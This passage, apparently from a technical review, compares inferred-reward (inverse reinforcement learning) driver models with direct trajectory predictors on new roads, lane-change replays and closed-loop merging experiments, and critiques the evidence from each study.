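Sun and colleagues' planner has other built-in knowledge besides the reference path that could explain its stability. Its hand-chosen features and its search for smooth trajectories could also keep predictions sensible on a new road, as could the vehicle models and collision-free samplers in other preference-based predictors. Most of this built-in knowledge works without an inferred reward. For example, a rule that moves each car along its reference path at its current speed uses no preferences or training data, but its predictions stay on the road as long as the path is right.

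The planner's stability is therefore weak evidence that the advantage comes from inferring preferences. Better evidence comes from comparing models that all infer a reward but differ in their built-in knowledge, and from testing direct predictors that have built-in knowledge but no reward.

### Four IRL methods on new merging roads

Wu and colleagues compared only IRL methods, so all of their models infer a reward. Their own sampling method, the local approximation of Levine and Koltun, and the version that replaces the normalising sum with the single best trajectory all use a weighted sum of four to six hand-chosen features as the reward. The fourth method, guided cost learning, trains one neural network as the reward and another as the driving policy, both on raw trajectories without hand-chosen features.

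The researchers trained each method on 80 trajectories of cars driving freely through one roundabout, and separately on 150 pairs of interacting cars at another. They then tested the models, without retraining, on merging roads with different layouts. The table gives the mean distance from the recorded trajectory in metres.

| Method | Free driving, familiar | Free driving, new | Interaction, familiar | Interaction, new |
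|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 0.21 | 0.74 | 0.066 | 0.072 |
| Best trajectory only | 0.29 | 0.89 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Local approximation | 0.23 | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Guided cost learning | 3.73 | 46.70 | 1.53 | 4.69 |

On the new roads, the errors of the three methods with hand-chosen features stayed within a metre, while the error of guided cost learning grew more than twelvefold in free driving and threefold in interaction. Guided cost learning also infers a reward, so inferring a reward is not enough on its own to make predictions transfer.

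However, guided cost learning had already failed on the familiar roads, where its error in free driving was 18 times that of the sampling method. Wu and colleagues suggest that the training sets were too small for the networks and that noise in the recordings made the problem worse. Results from a network that has not learned to predict one roundabout are weak evidence about whether a well-trained neural reward would transfer. Training on tens of thousands of examples might have given a different result.

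The average distances also combine the effects of the reward network and the policy network. A second measure in the paper comes closer to isolating the reward, because it scores the recorded trajectory against the same generated alternatives for every method. This measure, the negative log-likelihood (lower is better), rose in interaction from 1,197 to 2,899 for guided cost learning, but only from 516 to 572 for the sampling method. So the neural reward itself transferred badly, even when all the alternatives were feasible trajectories.

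Hand-chosen features did not guarantee stability either. In free driving, the sampling method's error grew 3.5 times, far more than the increase Sun and colleagues found for their planner. This may be because the reward learned from free driving puts almost no weight on sideways acceleration, so taking a sharper bend without slowing barely lowers it. The small errors in interaction are also less impressive than they look, because they cover only the stretch where the two cars affect each other and the generated trajectories share the recorded start and end conditions.

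### Road-aligned coordinates without a reward

A direct predictor can also measure position along a reference path and sideways from it, as Sun and colleagues' planner does. Ye, Zhou and Wang (2023), in *Improving the Generalizability of Trajectory Prediction Models with Frenét-Based Domain Normalization*, tested this on five predictors. In these coordinates, a car that follows its lane at 10 metres per second moves from (0, 0) to (10, 0) to (20, 0), whether the lane is straight or curved. For a network trained mostly on straight roads, the numbers from a curved lane therefore match ones already in its training data.

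The method chooses a reference path from the lane centrelines on the map. It measures how close each centreline lies to the car's past track, then shifts the centreline to pass through the car's current position and measures again to compare their shapes. The centreline with the best combined score becomes the path. Because this choice uses only past motion, it does not reveal the car's exit, unlike Sun and colleagues' true path. The path only defines the coordinates, so the network can still predict that the car will leave it.

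Ye and colleagues sorted about 245,000 Argoverse scenes into ten clusters by features such as how sharply the lanes bend. They trained on seven and held out three. The table gives minADE6 in metres over three seconds.

| Predictor | Ordinary coordinates, familiar | Ordinary coordinates, new | Road-aligned, familiar | Road-aligned, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 0.63 | 1.97 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
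| LSTM | 2.09 | 2.26 | 2.09 | 2.11 |
| WIMP | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| LaneGCN | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| HiVT | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

For the three strongest networks (WIMP, LaneGCN and HiVT), the increase in error on new road shapes fell from between 7% and 12% to less than 2%, but error on familiar roads rose by about 1%. The nearest-neighbour method, which predicts by looking up similar recorded trajectories, improved most, with its increase in error on new road shapes falling from 210% to 21%.

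The test suits the method because the held-out scenes differ mainly in road shape, which the new coordinates remove. The scenes come from the same two cities and fleet of cars as the training data, so the test is weak evidence about different drivers or denser traffic. The networks also lost little accuracy, since even the LSTM's error rose by only 8%, far less than that of Sun and colleagues' LSTM on new maps. Still, the nearest-neighbour result shows that a change of coordinates can remove most of a large loss of accuracy without a reward function. Much of the planner's advantage on new maps could also come from its coordinates.

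### Trajectories as smooth curves

*Improving Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving via Polynomial Representations* (Yao, Yan and colleagues, 2024) presents EP, a direct predictor with a weaker piece of built-in knowledge, that vehicles move smoothly. EP describes each car's past five seconds with a polynomial of degree five and each piece of lane with one of degree three. It predicts the car's position, speed and acceleration three and six seconds ahead, then fits a polynomial of degree six to those values and the current position. This describes a six-second trajectory with 14 numbers instead of the 120 needed for 60 separate positions. The polynomial keeps the predicted path smooth but does not prevent it from leaving the road or hitting another car.

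Yao and colleagues trained EP and two leading networks, QCNet and Forecast-MAE, on Argoverse 2 and tested them on Waymo data. *Beyond In-Distribution Performance* (Yao, Goehring and Reichardt, 2025) then did the reverse, training on Waymo and testing on Argoverse 2. Both studies converted the two datasets to the same format, with five seconds of history, one target per scene and no lane boundaries.

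EP comes in two versions. EP-Q is trained to predict six futures for every road user in the scene, as QCNet is, while EP-F focuses on the target, as Forecast-MAE does. The table gives minADE6 in metres over 4.1 seconds. The figures come from *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving*, which reran QCNet on Waymo with more of each map.

| Model | Argoverse 2, trained there | Argoverse 2, trained on Waymo | Waymo, trained there | Waymo, trained on Argoverse 2 |
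|---|---|---|---|---|
| QCNet | 0.400 | 0.678 | 0.348 | 0.516 |
| Forecast-MAE | 0.423 | 0.699 | 0.374 | 0.718 |
| EP-F | 0.476 | 0.687 | 0.369 | 0.608 |
| EP-Q | 0.491 | 0.611 | 0.359 | 0.530 |

Moving from Argoverse 2 to Waymo raised EP-Q's error by 8%, compared with 29% for QCNet and 70% for Forecast-MAE. QCNet was still slightly more accurate on Waymo because it started from a lower error. When each model was limited to one predicted trajectory, EP-Q was more accurate, with an average displacement error (ADE) of 1.14 metres, compared with 1.32 metres for QCNet.

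The polynomials explain only part of this. When the researchers trained the models on the target's motion alone, the error rose by 30% for EP, 49% for QCNet and 61% for Forecast-MAE. Training on every road user therefore reduced EP's rise in error from 30% to 8%, as large a gain as the polynomials gave. EP's small size does not fully explain it either. EP has about 0.3 million parameters, 4% as many as QCNet, but when Yao and colleagues shrank QCNet to 0.4 million, EP-Q had the lower error on Waymo.

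In the opposite direction, every model lost much more accuracy, between 70% and 95%, even though the Waymo training set was more than twice as large. Yao and colleagues suggest two reasons. Extending the Waymo history from 1.1 to 5 seconds may have moved the difficult manoeuvres into the part the models observe, so they had an easier task to learn from. Waymo's tracks are also less noisy, and polynomials may help most when a model trains on noisy tracks and is tested on clean ones. If so, part of EP's advantage comes from filtering out measurement noise, which has little to do with unfamiliar roads.

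The size of the loss also depends on the baseline. Compared with the same model trained on the target dataset, EP-Q's error was 48% higher on Waymo and 24% higher on Argoverse 2, so the larger loss is now on Waymo rather than Argoverse 2. QCNet's error was also 48% higher on Waymo, so EP-Q was no more stable there. EP-Q was still more stable on Argoverse 2, where QCNet's error was 70% higher.

Built-in knowledge can also be slightly wrong. Yao and colleagues added mirror images of the training scenes, which assumes that left and right are interchangeable, even though cars in a mirrored American street keep to the left. The mirrored scenes lowered EP-F's single-trajectory ADE on Argoverse 2 from 1.08 to 1.06 metres but raised it on Waymo from 1.32 to 1.35.

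### Destinations and vehicle physics

Lu, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Generalizable and Interpretable Motion Prediction*, built assumptions about uncertainty into their model. (They are not the Lu and colleagues who moved a driver model from Germany to China.) One network predicts where the vehicle will be at the end of the prediction period, as a mixture of several likely areas, and a second fills in the path. The map and the traffic determine the centre of each area, but only the recent traffic determines its width. This is meant to stop the first network from linking uncertainty to particular places.

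For each area, the variational Bayes model outputs a probability distribution over possible centres and widths, whereas an ordinary network would output one of each. The model then averages over this distribution. The resulting areas have heavier tails than a normal bell curve, so the model gives more probability to destinations far from its best guess.

Lu and colleagues trained the model on one type of road in the INTERACTION data and tested it on another. The table gives minADE6 in metres over three seconds.

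| Trained on | Tested at intersections | Tested at roundabouts |
|---|---|---|
| Intersections | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Roundabouts | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Full dataset | 0.31 | 0.32 |

The model trained on intersections had a 9% higher error at roundabouts than at intersections, and its error at roundabouts was 39% higher than that of the model trained on them. The roundabout model's error was 27% higher at intersections than at roundabouts, but it still matched the model trained on intersections. Training on the full dataset had a far larger effect, cutting the error at intersections by almost half.

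The model trained on INTERACTION had an error of 0.92 metres on Argoverse, compared with 0.78 metres for the model trained on Argoverse. On INTERACTION, the model trained on Argoverse had an error of 0.37 metres, compared with 0.25 metres for the one trained on INTERACTION. These increases in error are moderate, so a direct predictor with this structure can transfer fairly well. But Lu and colleagues tested no other model under the same shifts, so their results do not show that the structure is the reason.

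*A Generalizable Physics-guided Causal Model for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving* adds vehicle dynamics. It describes a car by position (x, y), heading θ and speed v, and computes its movement from

dx/dt = v cos θ, dy/dt = v sin θ

A network supplies only the turning rate and the acceleration, so these initial trajectories cannot slide sideways. Further layers then adjust them to the road and traffic. The paper reports that the model had lower errors than the baselines when trained on Pittsburgh and tested on the two nuScenes cities. But the network was also trained to make similar predictions when half of its map features were replaced with random numbers, so the physics may not explain all of the improvement.

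### An experiment that would separate the causes

A factorial experiment tests every combination of two or more factors. Here the factors would be an inferred reward and built-in structure, which gives four kinds of model. Existing studies provide examples of each:

| | No inferred reward | Inferred reward |
|---|---|---|
| Little structure | Sun and colleagues' LSTM; the ordinary networks in Ye and colleagues | Guided cost learning in Wu and colleagues |
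| Much structure | Road-aligned networks in Ye and colleagues; EP; the variational Bayes model | Sun and colleagues' planner; the other three methods in Wu and colleagues |

No study appears to have tested all four combinations on the same data and the same shifts. Sun and colleagues compared two models that differ in both factors, so their result combines the effects of both. Ye and colleagues and the two EP studies changed the structure in models without a reward. Wu and colleagues changed it in models with a reward, though guided cost learning hardly learned the task. In their ablation, Li and colleagues changed the reward in a network with little structure. Konstantinidis and colleagues also held the network fixed, but they introduced the reward together with training in a simulator.

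The most informative missing comparison is between two models with the same structure, only one of which infers a reward. On new maps, Sun and colleagues' planner had an ADE of 1.06 metres, and their LSTM's was 0.63 metres higher. If a road-aligned LSTM with the same reference path had reached 1.10 metres, the inferred reward would account for at most 0.04 metres of that gap. If it had reached only 1.60, the reward and the planner together would account for 0.54.

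Even that comparison would not separate the effect of planning from the effect of inferring preferences, because a planner needs some reward to maximise. The experiment should therefore include a planner that has the same features but uses weights an engineer sets by hand. If it predicted driving on new roads as well as the planner with learned weights, the advantage would come from planning with sensible features, and inferring the weights would not improve the predictions.

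Learning a reward is also more similar to predicting trajectories directly than it looks. When Wu and colleagues train on a fixed list of generated trajectories, they use essentially the same formula as a classifier that learns to pick the recorded trajectory from a list. Their score counts as a reward because it is restricted to a weighted sum of a few features, with the same weights on every road. Comparing it with a neural network that scores the same list but can use the whole scene would be a good test of whether the restriction itself helps on unseen roads.

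All the models would need to be given the same reference path, or all would have to predict it. The experiment could use the splits made by Navarro and colleagues, which keep the recording method and data format fixed and whose shifted test sets overlap by at most 9%. It should repeat each training run, report errors in metres as well as percentages, and vary the amount of training data from about a hundred examples to tens of thousands. Built-in structure probably matters most when data are scarce, so a planner that performs best when trained on 80 recordings might have no advantage over a road-aligned network when both are trained on 40,000.

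## How well do inferred preferences describe real drivers?

An inferred reward is unlikely to predict driving on a new road if it cannot reproduce the recordings it came from. In *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021) tested a well-known inverse reinforcement learning model that Sadigh and colleagues had designed for automated cars that plan around the reactions of human drivers. In most cases, the model failed to reproduce the recordings its reward was inferred from.

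### Replaying 5,581 lane changes

Siebinga and colleagues extracted all 5,581 single lane changes to the left from 57 of the 60 highD motorway recordings. They left out changes to the right because German drivers must use the right-hand lane when it is free, and the model's reward has no term for that rule.

The reward has four features: the squared difference from a desired speed, the position in the lane, the distance to the road edge and the distance to other cars. The researchers treated each lane change as a different driver and fitted its weights separately, using Levine and Koltun's local approximation. The method produced no usable weights for 2,302 of the lane changes.

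They then placed each of the 3,279 models at the start of the lane change it had been fitted to and let it drive. They also gave it the nearby cars' exact future paths. The road, traffic and driver were the same as in training, so distribution shift cannot explain the results.

| Outcome | Number | Share of fitted models | Share of all lane changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed lane, as the human had | 1,318 | 40.2% | 23.6% |
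| Collided | 875 | 26.7% | 15.7% |
| Stayed in lane | 593 | 18.1% | 10.6% |
| Left the road | 493 | 15.0% | 8.8% |
| Fitting failed | 2,302 | – | 41.2% |

Fewer than a quarter of the recordings produced a model that changed lane without crashing or leaving the road. The collision count may be somewhat too high, because the surrounding cars followed their recorded tracks and could not brake for a model that drove differently from the human. The fixed tracks do not explain why some models left the road.

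### The right manoeuvre, and the right way to do it

Siebinga and colleagues distinguish tactical from operational behaviour, as research on human drivers does. Tactical behaviour is the choice of manoeuvre, such as changing lane or following the car ahead. Operational behaviour is how the driver carries it out, for instance how much room they leave. An average position error mixes the two, so the researchers check the manoeuvre first and examine its execution only if a human driver might have made the same manoeuvre.

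The models that changed lane left smaller safety margins than the human drivers did. When they crossed the lane marking, the inverse of their time to collision with the car ahead averaged 0.47 per second, compared with 0.19 for the humans. These values correspond to about two seconds and five seconds before impact, respectively, if both cars hold their speed. The time gap to the car ahead averaged 0.85 seconds for the models and 1.05 for the humans. Both differences are statistically clear but fairly small compared with the variation between lane changes, so many of the models' lane changes would be hard to distinguish from human ones.

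Execution was worse among the models that stayed in lane. People following another car let the gap vary around a comfortable distance, but most of the models closed in and tailgated.

### Why the fitted models crashed

Siebinga and colleagues looked at individual trajectories and traced the errors to the model's assumptions and to how the fitting procedure responded to them.

The model's planning horizon was five video frames, or 0.2 seconds, in which a car at the average recorded speed travels 6 metres. Some drivers moved into a slow, crowded left lane to get past a truck further ahead. The benefit of this lane change comes many seconds later, so no set of weights can make it worthwhile within 0.2 seconds.

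The short horizon could also help explain why models left the road. Their sideways acceleration was limited to 1.63 metres per second squared, so a car drifting sideways at 1.5 metres per second would need about 0.9 seconds to stop drifting. A planner with a 0.2-second horizon may start correcting too late. Siebinga and colleagues did not test longer horizons.

The collision feature penalises closeness using a fixed shape around each car and ignores how fast the two cars are approaching each other. Drivers who change lane often move into an area where this penalty is high. The fitting procedure can change only the penalty's weight, so it accounts for these moves by setting the weight low, as if drivers hardly minded being close to other cars. With that low weight, the planner still incurs a slight penalty for entering the left lane but almost none for failing to brake, so its car stays in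 its lane and hits the car in front.

Siebinga and colleagues would have expected the same flawed feature to cause mainly timing errors with hand-picked weights. Inferring the weights led to collisions instead. This counts against preference-based prediction, because the inference made a poor description of drivers worse.

The speed feature measured how far a car departed from its desired speed, which the researchers took to be its highest recorded speed. In 97% of the failed fits, the procedure pushed strongly towards rewarding these departures, which can make the local approximation fail. The researchers saw no such push in 100 randomly chosen successful fits. One likely reason is that the fitting step assumed drivers could set their speed directly. Under that assumption, a driver who takes several seconds to accelerate seems to prefer going slowly. Restricting the sign of the feature's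 weight might have prevented some of these failures, but the feature itself may also be unsuitable for real traffic.

Levine and Koltun's method allows for a recorded driver who falls somewhat short of the best trajectory, but the planner always picks the best one. A small pull towards the road edge that makes no meaningful difference during fitting can therefore take the car off the road once the planner has followed it for several seconds.

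The study did not change these assumptions one at a time, so it does not show which mattered most. Siebinga and colleagues doubt that more recordings per driver would help much, because they mainly blame the features. They expect similar problems in other models that penalise distance alone, and recommend features based on time to collision.

### An IRL model that fits better

Huang, Wu and Lv (2020) made different choices on nearly all of these points in *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a study of driving on a Californian motorway.

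| | Model tested by Siebinga and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Planning horizon | 0.2 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Alternatives considered in fitting | Small variations on the recording | About 30 trajectories with different speeds and lanes |
| Speed | Squared difference from the car's top recorded speed | The speed itself |
| Closeness | Distance to other cars | Time gap to the cars in front and behind |
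| Collisions | No separate term | A fixed penalty, not learned |
| Effect on others | Not included | How hard other cars have to brake |
| Surrounding cars | Follow the recording | Brake if the driver gets too close |

Huang and colleagues also included acceleration and jerk. They fitted an individual reward to each of 100 drivers and, separately, one shared reward to 150 clips from 20 vehicles. The model ranks the generated trajectories by probability. The error is the distance after five seconds between the recorded position and the closest of the three most probable trajectories. The last column shows results when forecasts replace the recorded movements of the surrounding traffic, because a car on the road would have only forecasts.

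| Model | Error on training clips | Error on test clips | Test clips, forecast traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal reward | 1.57 m | 2.07 m | 2.32 m |
| Shared reward | 2.23 m | 2.68 m | 2.72 m |
| Standard driving formulas | – | 4.50 m | – |
| Constant velocity | – | 4.99 m | – |

Both rewards beat the formulas by a wide margin, although the formulas had only one attempt per clip and the IRL models had three. Huang and colleagues did not count how often their model chose the right lane or predicted a crash. Their results show that an IRL model can predict cars' positions reasonably well, but not whether it would pass the manoeuvre test.

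The term for making others brake was one of two design choices tested separately, and removing it raised the shared reward's test error from 2.68 to 3.41 metres. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) had reached a similar conclusion from 153 lane changes on another Californian motorway, where adding a courtesy feature helped the learned cost function reproduce drivers' behaviour more accurately.

The other test kept the surrounding cars on their recorded paths in the alternatives used for fitting. The shared reward then fitted the training clips slightly better, but its test error rose to 3.17 metres. If other cars never brake for the driver, pulling in ahead of one looks like a crash, so the model learns from a distorted picture of the driver's options.

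Learning the weights also seems to help when the features are adequate. *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (2022) compared learned weights with weights hand-tuned by an expert, using the same prediction module for both. The learned weights matched human choices significantly better, and two IRL methods performed about equally well. This is part of the comparison needed to support inferring preferences, but it did not involve unfamiliar roads.

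### How far ahead drivers look

A five-second horizon is better than a 0.2-second one, but any fixed horizon may be wrong for some situations. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) lets the horizon vary. It uses recordings of 47 people overtaking cars in a simple driving simulation. The method trains several policies on one shared reward. Each policy counts rewards explicitly over a different period, between 2.4 and 4.8 seconds, and estimates the value of everything later. Another network weights the policies according to the current situation.

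The table shows how often each model's most probable action matched the participant's, in traffic scenarios kept out of training.

| Model | Correct actions |
|---|---|
| Standard adversarial IRL, unlimited horizon | 62.9% |
| One horizon of 2.4 seconds | 65.4% |
| Mixture of horizons, fixed within each episode | 67.5% |
| Mixture of horizons that depends on the situation | 71.8% |
| Behaviour cloning | 79.4% |

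The standard and situation-dependent methods learned similar rewards, with an average correlation of 0.86. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from better assumptions about how people plan rather than from a different account of what they want. But repeated training runs gave different estimates of how individual participants changed their planning horizon near other cars, so the inferred horizons are not yet a reliable measure of foresight.

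Behaviour cloning still predicted individual actions best, as its training objective would suggest. A simple rule based on time to collision did equally well, so a score of 79.4% may not be hard to reach. When the models drove whole episodes, the situation-dependent IRL model matched the participants' success rates slightly better than behaviour cloning did.

### Will the driver cut in?

In *Game-Theoretic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Competitive Human Driving*, Song (2026) also used the highD recordings, but asked only whether a driver would move into a gap in the next lane within three seconds. The driver was alongside a gap of 1.0 to 4.5 seconds and travelling at a different speed from the car behind the gap. Song learned rewards for this driver and the driver of that car, and treated their choices as a game between noisily rational players.

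The most precise version was right in 51% of the cases where it predicted a cut-in, but it found only 24% of the real ones. Adding features for the preceding half-second raised the share it found to 49% and lowered its precision to 42%. Both versions predicted cut-ins better than chance, since only about 21.5% of the situations ended in one. But both were less accurate overall (76.4% and 72.1%) than always predicting no cut-in (78.5%), partly because Song deliberately gave the rarer cut-ins extra weight.

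Song also reports 11 times the precision of an earlier model based on physical formulas, and gives that model's precision as 4.4%. The 4.4% does not fit the other figures in the same table. A model that finds 39% of cut-ins and correctly identifies 74.3% of the other cases would have a precision of about 29% at this frequency of cut-ins.

Some of the remaining error may be unavoidable. Song points out that two situations with almost identical speeds and gaps can end differently because one driver is tired, distracted or in a bad mood. None of this appears in drone footage, so models fitted directly to trajectories have the same limit.

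### Direct predictors have the same problem

Fitting trajectories directly does not necessarily solve the problem. Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, trained three networks on highD to output a driver's acceleration and let them drive on a simulated three-lane motorway. The networks crashed in 45% to 63% of cases and left the road in 5% to 75%. Three standard driving formulas with parameters fitted to the same data almost never crashed or left the road.

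The network that crashed most often also came closest to the human distributions of speed, acceleration and spacing, so a model can have realistic statistics and still crash. The networks were fairly simple, and small errors accumulate when a network controls a car, so their crash rates are not directly comparable with those of Siebinga and colleagues.

*Beyond RMSE* (2022) tested whether three machine-learned predictors reproduced specific kinds of interaction in American motorway traffic. The predictors captured the tendency for the car with the advantage in speed and position to pass a merging point first, but struggled with courtesy lane changes, in which a driver moves over to make room. An engineer can add a courtesy term to a reward, as Huang and colleagues in effect did, while a direct predictor has to learn the pattern from what may be few examples.

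### One reward for every driver?

A shared reward describes an average driver and may fit neither cautious nor pushy drivers. In Huang and colleagues' tests, giving each driver a personal reward lowered the error by 23%, but the true gain is likely to be smaller. Each driver spent only 50 to 70 seconds on the recorded stretch of road, and the researchers cut that drive into 50 five-second clips, which must overlap heavily. They assigned the clips to training and testing at random, so most test clips probably share several seconds with a training clip, which favours the personal rewards.

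Huang and colleagues' averages suggest that personal rewards are less robust than the shared one, although the researchers conclude the opposite. From training to test clips, the error grew by 31% for personal rewards and 20% for the shared one. When forecasts replaced the recorded traffic, it grew by a further 12% and under 2%, respectively. Personal rewards still had the lower error, but their advantage shrank from 0.62 to 0.41 metres.

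The test also used the same 640 metres of road as the training. A reward fitted to one minute of driving may reflect that minute's traffic, or the driver's hurry that morning, as much as any lasting preference. Siebinga and colleagues' model had separate weights for every lane change, but even weights this specific could not make up for poor features.

There is better evidence that driving styles differ consistently. *Driving Like Yourself* (2026) used a reward model to describe styles and found smaller differences within a style than between styles in the same scenario. Comparing drivers in the same scenario helps separate the driver's effect on behaviour from that of the traffic, but it does not show that a style carries over to a new road.

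Learning a separate reward for each driver is impractical for predicting how strangers will drive. Huang and colleagues needed 35 clips and about 18 minutes of computing per driver, but an automated car may see another vehicle for only a few seconds. Some researchers therefore group drivers by style and learn one reward per group, an approach that *A Survey on Data-Driven Modeling of Human Drivers' Lane-Changing Decisions* (2025) describes. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2020) learn a distribution of cost functions in *Expressing Diverse Human Driving Behavior with Probabilistic Rewards and Online Inference*. In their user study, the extracted driving styles matched how people interpreted the same driving.

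A car can then narrow down the possibilities as it observes a driver. Suppose it starts with equal odds that the driver is pushy or cautious, and sees the driver close a gap, which pushy drivers do 80% of the time and cautious ones 20%. The probability that the driver is pushy rises to 80%, and a second, independent observation of the same kind raises it to 94%. Until it has made such observations, the car has to plan for both types.

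A single reward may not be enough to describe even one driver. Ozkan, Rocque and Ma (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Based Stochastic Driver Behavior Learning*, fitted a distribution of cost functions to each person in a driving simulator, and this replicated the person's driving better than a single cost function did. Every such addition makes a model fit familiar driving better but weakens the original argument for inferring preferences, because if the reward may change with the situation, the model needs a rule for how it changes, and that rule must also hold on new roads.

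### Drivers in other countries

Lu and colleagues transferred a model from German motorways to Chinese and American ones, and compared it with and without recalibration on a little local data. Their results give an idea of how much a reward can depend on the place. The table gives the error in time to collision over 100 randomly selected cases per country.

| Model | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
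| German model, unchanged | 5.5 s | 5.3 s |
| German model, recalibrated | 1.8 s | 0.42 s |
| LSTM trained on 80% of the local data | 2.4 s | 3.4 s |
| LSTM trained on 30% of the local data | 8.0 s | 11.4 s |

Recalibration cut the error by two thirds in China and by more than 90% in the United States, so the preferences learned in Germany needed adjusting for both countries. This was almost impossible to see from average speeds. In China, the unchanged model was within 0.3 metres per second of the recorded average for slow, medium and fast drivers. Still, the unchanged model had a smaller error in time to collision than the LSTM trained on 30% of the local data, which suggests that some of what it had learned in Germany was useful elsewhere, or that the LSTM was a weak baseline.

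Some of the difference that the recalibration corrected may again be due to congestion rather than culture. The drivers whom Lu and colleagues class as "conservative" in the Chinese recordings averaged 2.3 metres per second, or about 8 kilometres per hour, which is the speed of queuing traffic on a motorway.

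## Which models hold up when a car acts on their predictions?

Most of the errors reported so far come from open-loop tests, in which no car acts on the predictions. Acting on them can itself cause a distribution shift. If a car edges into a gap because its model predicts that the driver behind will brake, that driver may then be in a situation that appears nowhere in the recordings, even if they cover the road well.

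Researchers have tested models of human driving in closed loop, where a model's output helps create the situations it later encounters. In these tests, the models forecast other drivers for a planner, drove the automated car itself, or controlled the traffic in a simulator. Only forecasting is prediction in the usual sense.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a model that imitates drivers makes a mistake with probability ε at each step, as long as it stays in situations like those in its training data. If mistakes had no lasting effect, it would make εT of them on average over T steps. In the worst case, the first mistake takes the car somewhere unfamiliar and the model gets every later step wrong. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is at most ε, and it then costs T − t + 1 wrong steps. The expected total is at most

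ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

which grows with εT². With ε at 0.001 and ten steps per second, an eight-second run would contain 0.08 mistakes if they did no lasting harm, and up to 3.2 if the model never recovered. Over 16 seconds, the figures are 0.16 and up to 12.9.

Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (human-robot interaction) that a network predicting a human driver's behaviour for a planner also has this problem, because the car's plans determine which situations the network has to predict. The problem also arises when a simulator moves a car by querying a trajectory predictor at every step. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* explains that the predictor then acts as an imitation policy that has never learned to correct its own deviations.

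One remedy is to let the model drive, ask an expert what they would have done in the situations it reached, and add the answers to the training data. This takes many rounds of expert time. A reward function might make those rounds unnecessary because it can score any situation, while a recording shows the right action only along the path that was driven. But the reward may be wrong in situations that nobody recorded, and a planner that maximises it can steer the car into those situations. The IRL models that crashed or left the road in the motorway replay had this kind of fault.

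### A merge that depends on the other driver

Swamy and colleagues compared the two families in a simulated merge. An automated car drives in the middle of three lanes, with two trucks ahead blocking the middle and right lanes. A simulated human driver is behind it in the middle or left lane. The car does best by moving into the left lane in front of the human, who will slow down to make room. If it waits for the human to pass, it loses time.

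The simulated human plans five steps ahead, trading off distance to the other car, distance to the lane edges, forward progress, gentle control and staying on the road. The human also knows the automated car's plan, as in the best-response models described earlier. The IRL model uses the same features and planning method, so it only has to learn their weights. The directly fitted model is a small neural network that predicts the human's plan from both cars' recent motion and the automated car's plan. The automated car chooses its actions with the same kind of planner whichever model it uses.

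Swamy and colleagues first trained both models on data of the human driving alone. They then trained them on growing amounts of data in which another car passed near the human at constant speed, so the two influenced each other only mildly. They trained each model five times for each amount of data.

The IRL model led the car to merge in front of the human before it had any interaction data. At that point, the two models made very similar predictions for any given plan, but their predictions responded differently to changes in the plan. In the IRL model, moving the planned path towards the human's lane made the predicted human slow down, because the reward includes a penalty for closeness. The network's prediction hardly changed, so the planner let the human pass and merged behind.

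More data of the mild kind did not help the network. Collecting data while the car drove with the network's own predictions, the usual remedy for compounding error, did not help either. The car never tried to merge in front of a human, so the data never showed a human making room, and the network could not learn that one would.

The network improved only when its training data included drives by a car that planned with advance knowledge of how the human would react. With these near-optimal merges, it matched the IRL model's performance but needed about ten times as much data. The paper is not quite consistent about this, since its text reports equal performance while a figure caption says that the car using the network still waited, on average, for the human to pass.

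This is the clearest demonstration of why a model of preferences might help a car that influences other drivers, but it is weaker evidence for inferring those preferences from data. Recordings of someone driving alone cannot show how much they mind being close to another car, so the weight on that preference, which made the first merges possible, must have come largely from the model's starting values. Swamy and colleagues say that with a different starting point and no interaction in the data, the IRL model would have failed in the same way as the network. The early advantage came from including a collision term and planning with it.

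They also chose a task in which the car's influence on the human driver would matter. In an earlier version, the car came up behind the human and tried to get them to move aside, and almost any wrong prediction still led to the right plan.

### Simulated drivers who break the assumptions

In the first comparison, the driver matched the IRL model's assumptions exactly, so Swamy and colleagues built eight drivers who did not. In one experiment, they retrained both models on each new driver and gave the network data from near-optimal driving where possible. In another, they tested the models trained on the original driver on the new drivers, without retraining. The table shows the results of this transfer test for seven of the eight drivers.

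| Simulated driver | Change from the original | Better model without retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Obstructed view | Cannot see cars in blind spots | IRL |
| Short-sighted | Plans one step ahead instead of five | IRL |
| Limited control | Half the acceleration and turning limits | IRL |
| Panicking | Drives slowly and stops if a car gets close behind | IRL |
| Aggressive | Wants to stay in front of the automated car | IRL |
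| Cautious | Swerves away if the car angles towards their lane | Both kept their performance |
| Protective of blind spots | Dislikes having a car there | Both kept their performance |

The IRL model transferred better overall, but three of its successes were with drivers who had become slower. Merging in front of slow drivers is easier, so the car only needed to keep attempting the same merge, and it earned more reward with them than with the original driver. The network's predictions became worse because the new drivers' motion was unlike its training data.

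With retraining, the IRL model did better at first for every driver the paper shows, and the network later matched it in most cases. Surprisingly, the network never did better than the IRL model, even though the IRL model's assumptions were wrong and more data could not correct them.

The aggressive driver shows why. The IRL model predicted that this driver would slow down for the merge much more than the driver actually did. Because the planner looked only a few steps ahead, an accurate forecast made merging in front look unattractive, while the wrong forecast made it look good. Merging in front did earn more reward over the whole drive, so the prediction error cancelled out the effect of the short planning horizon.

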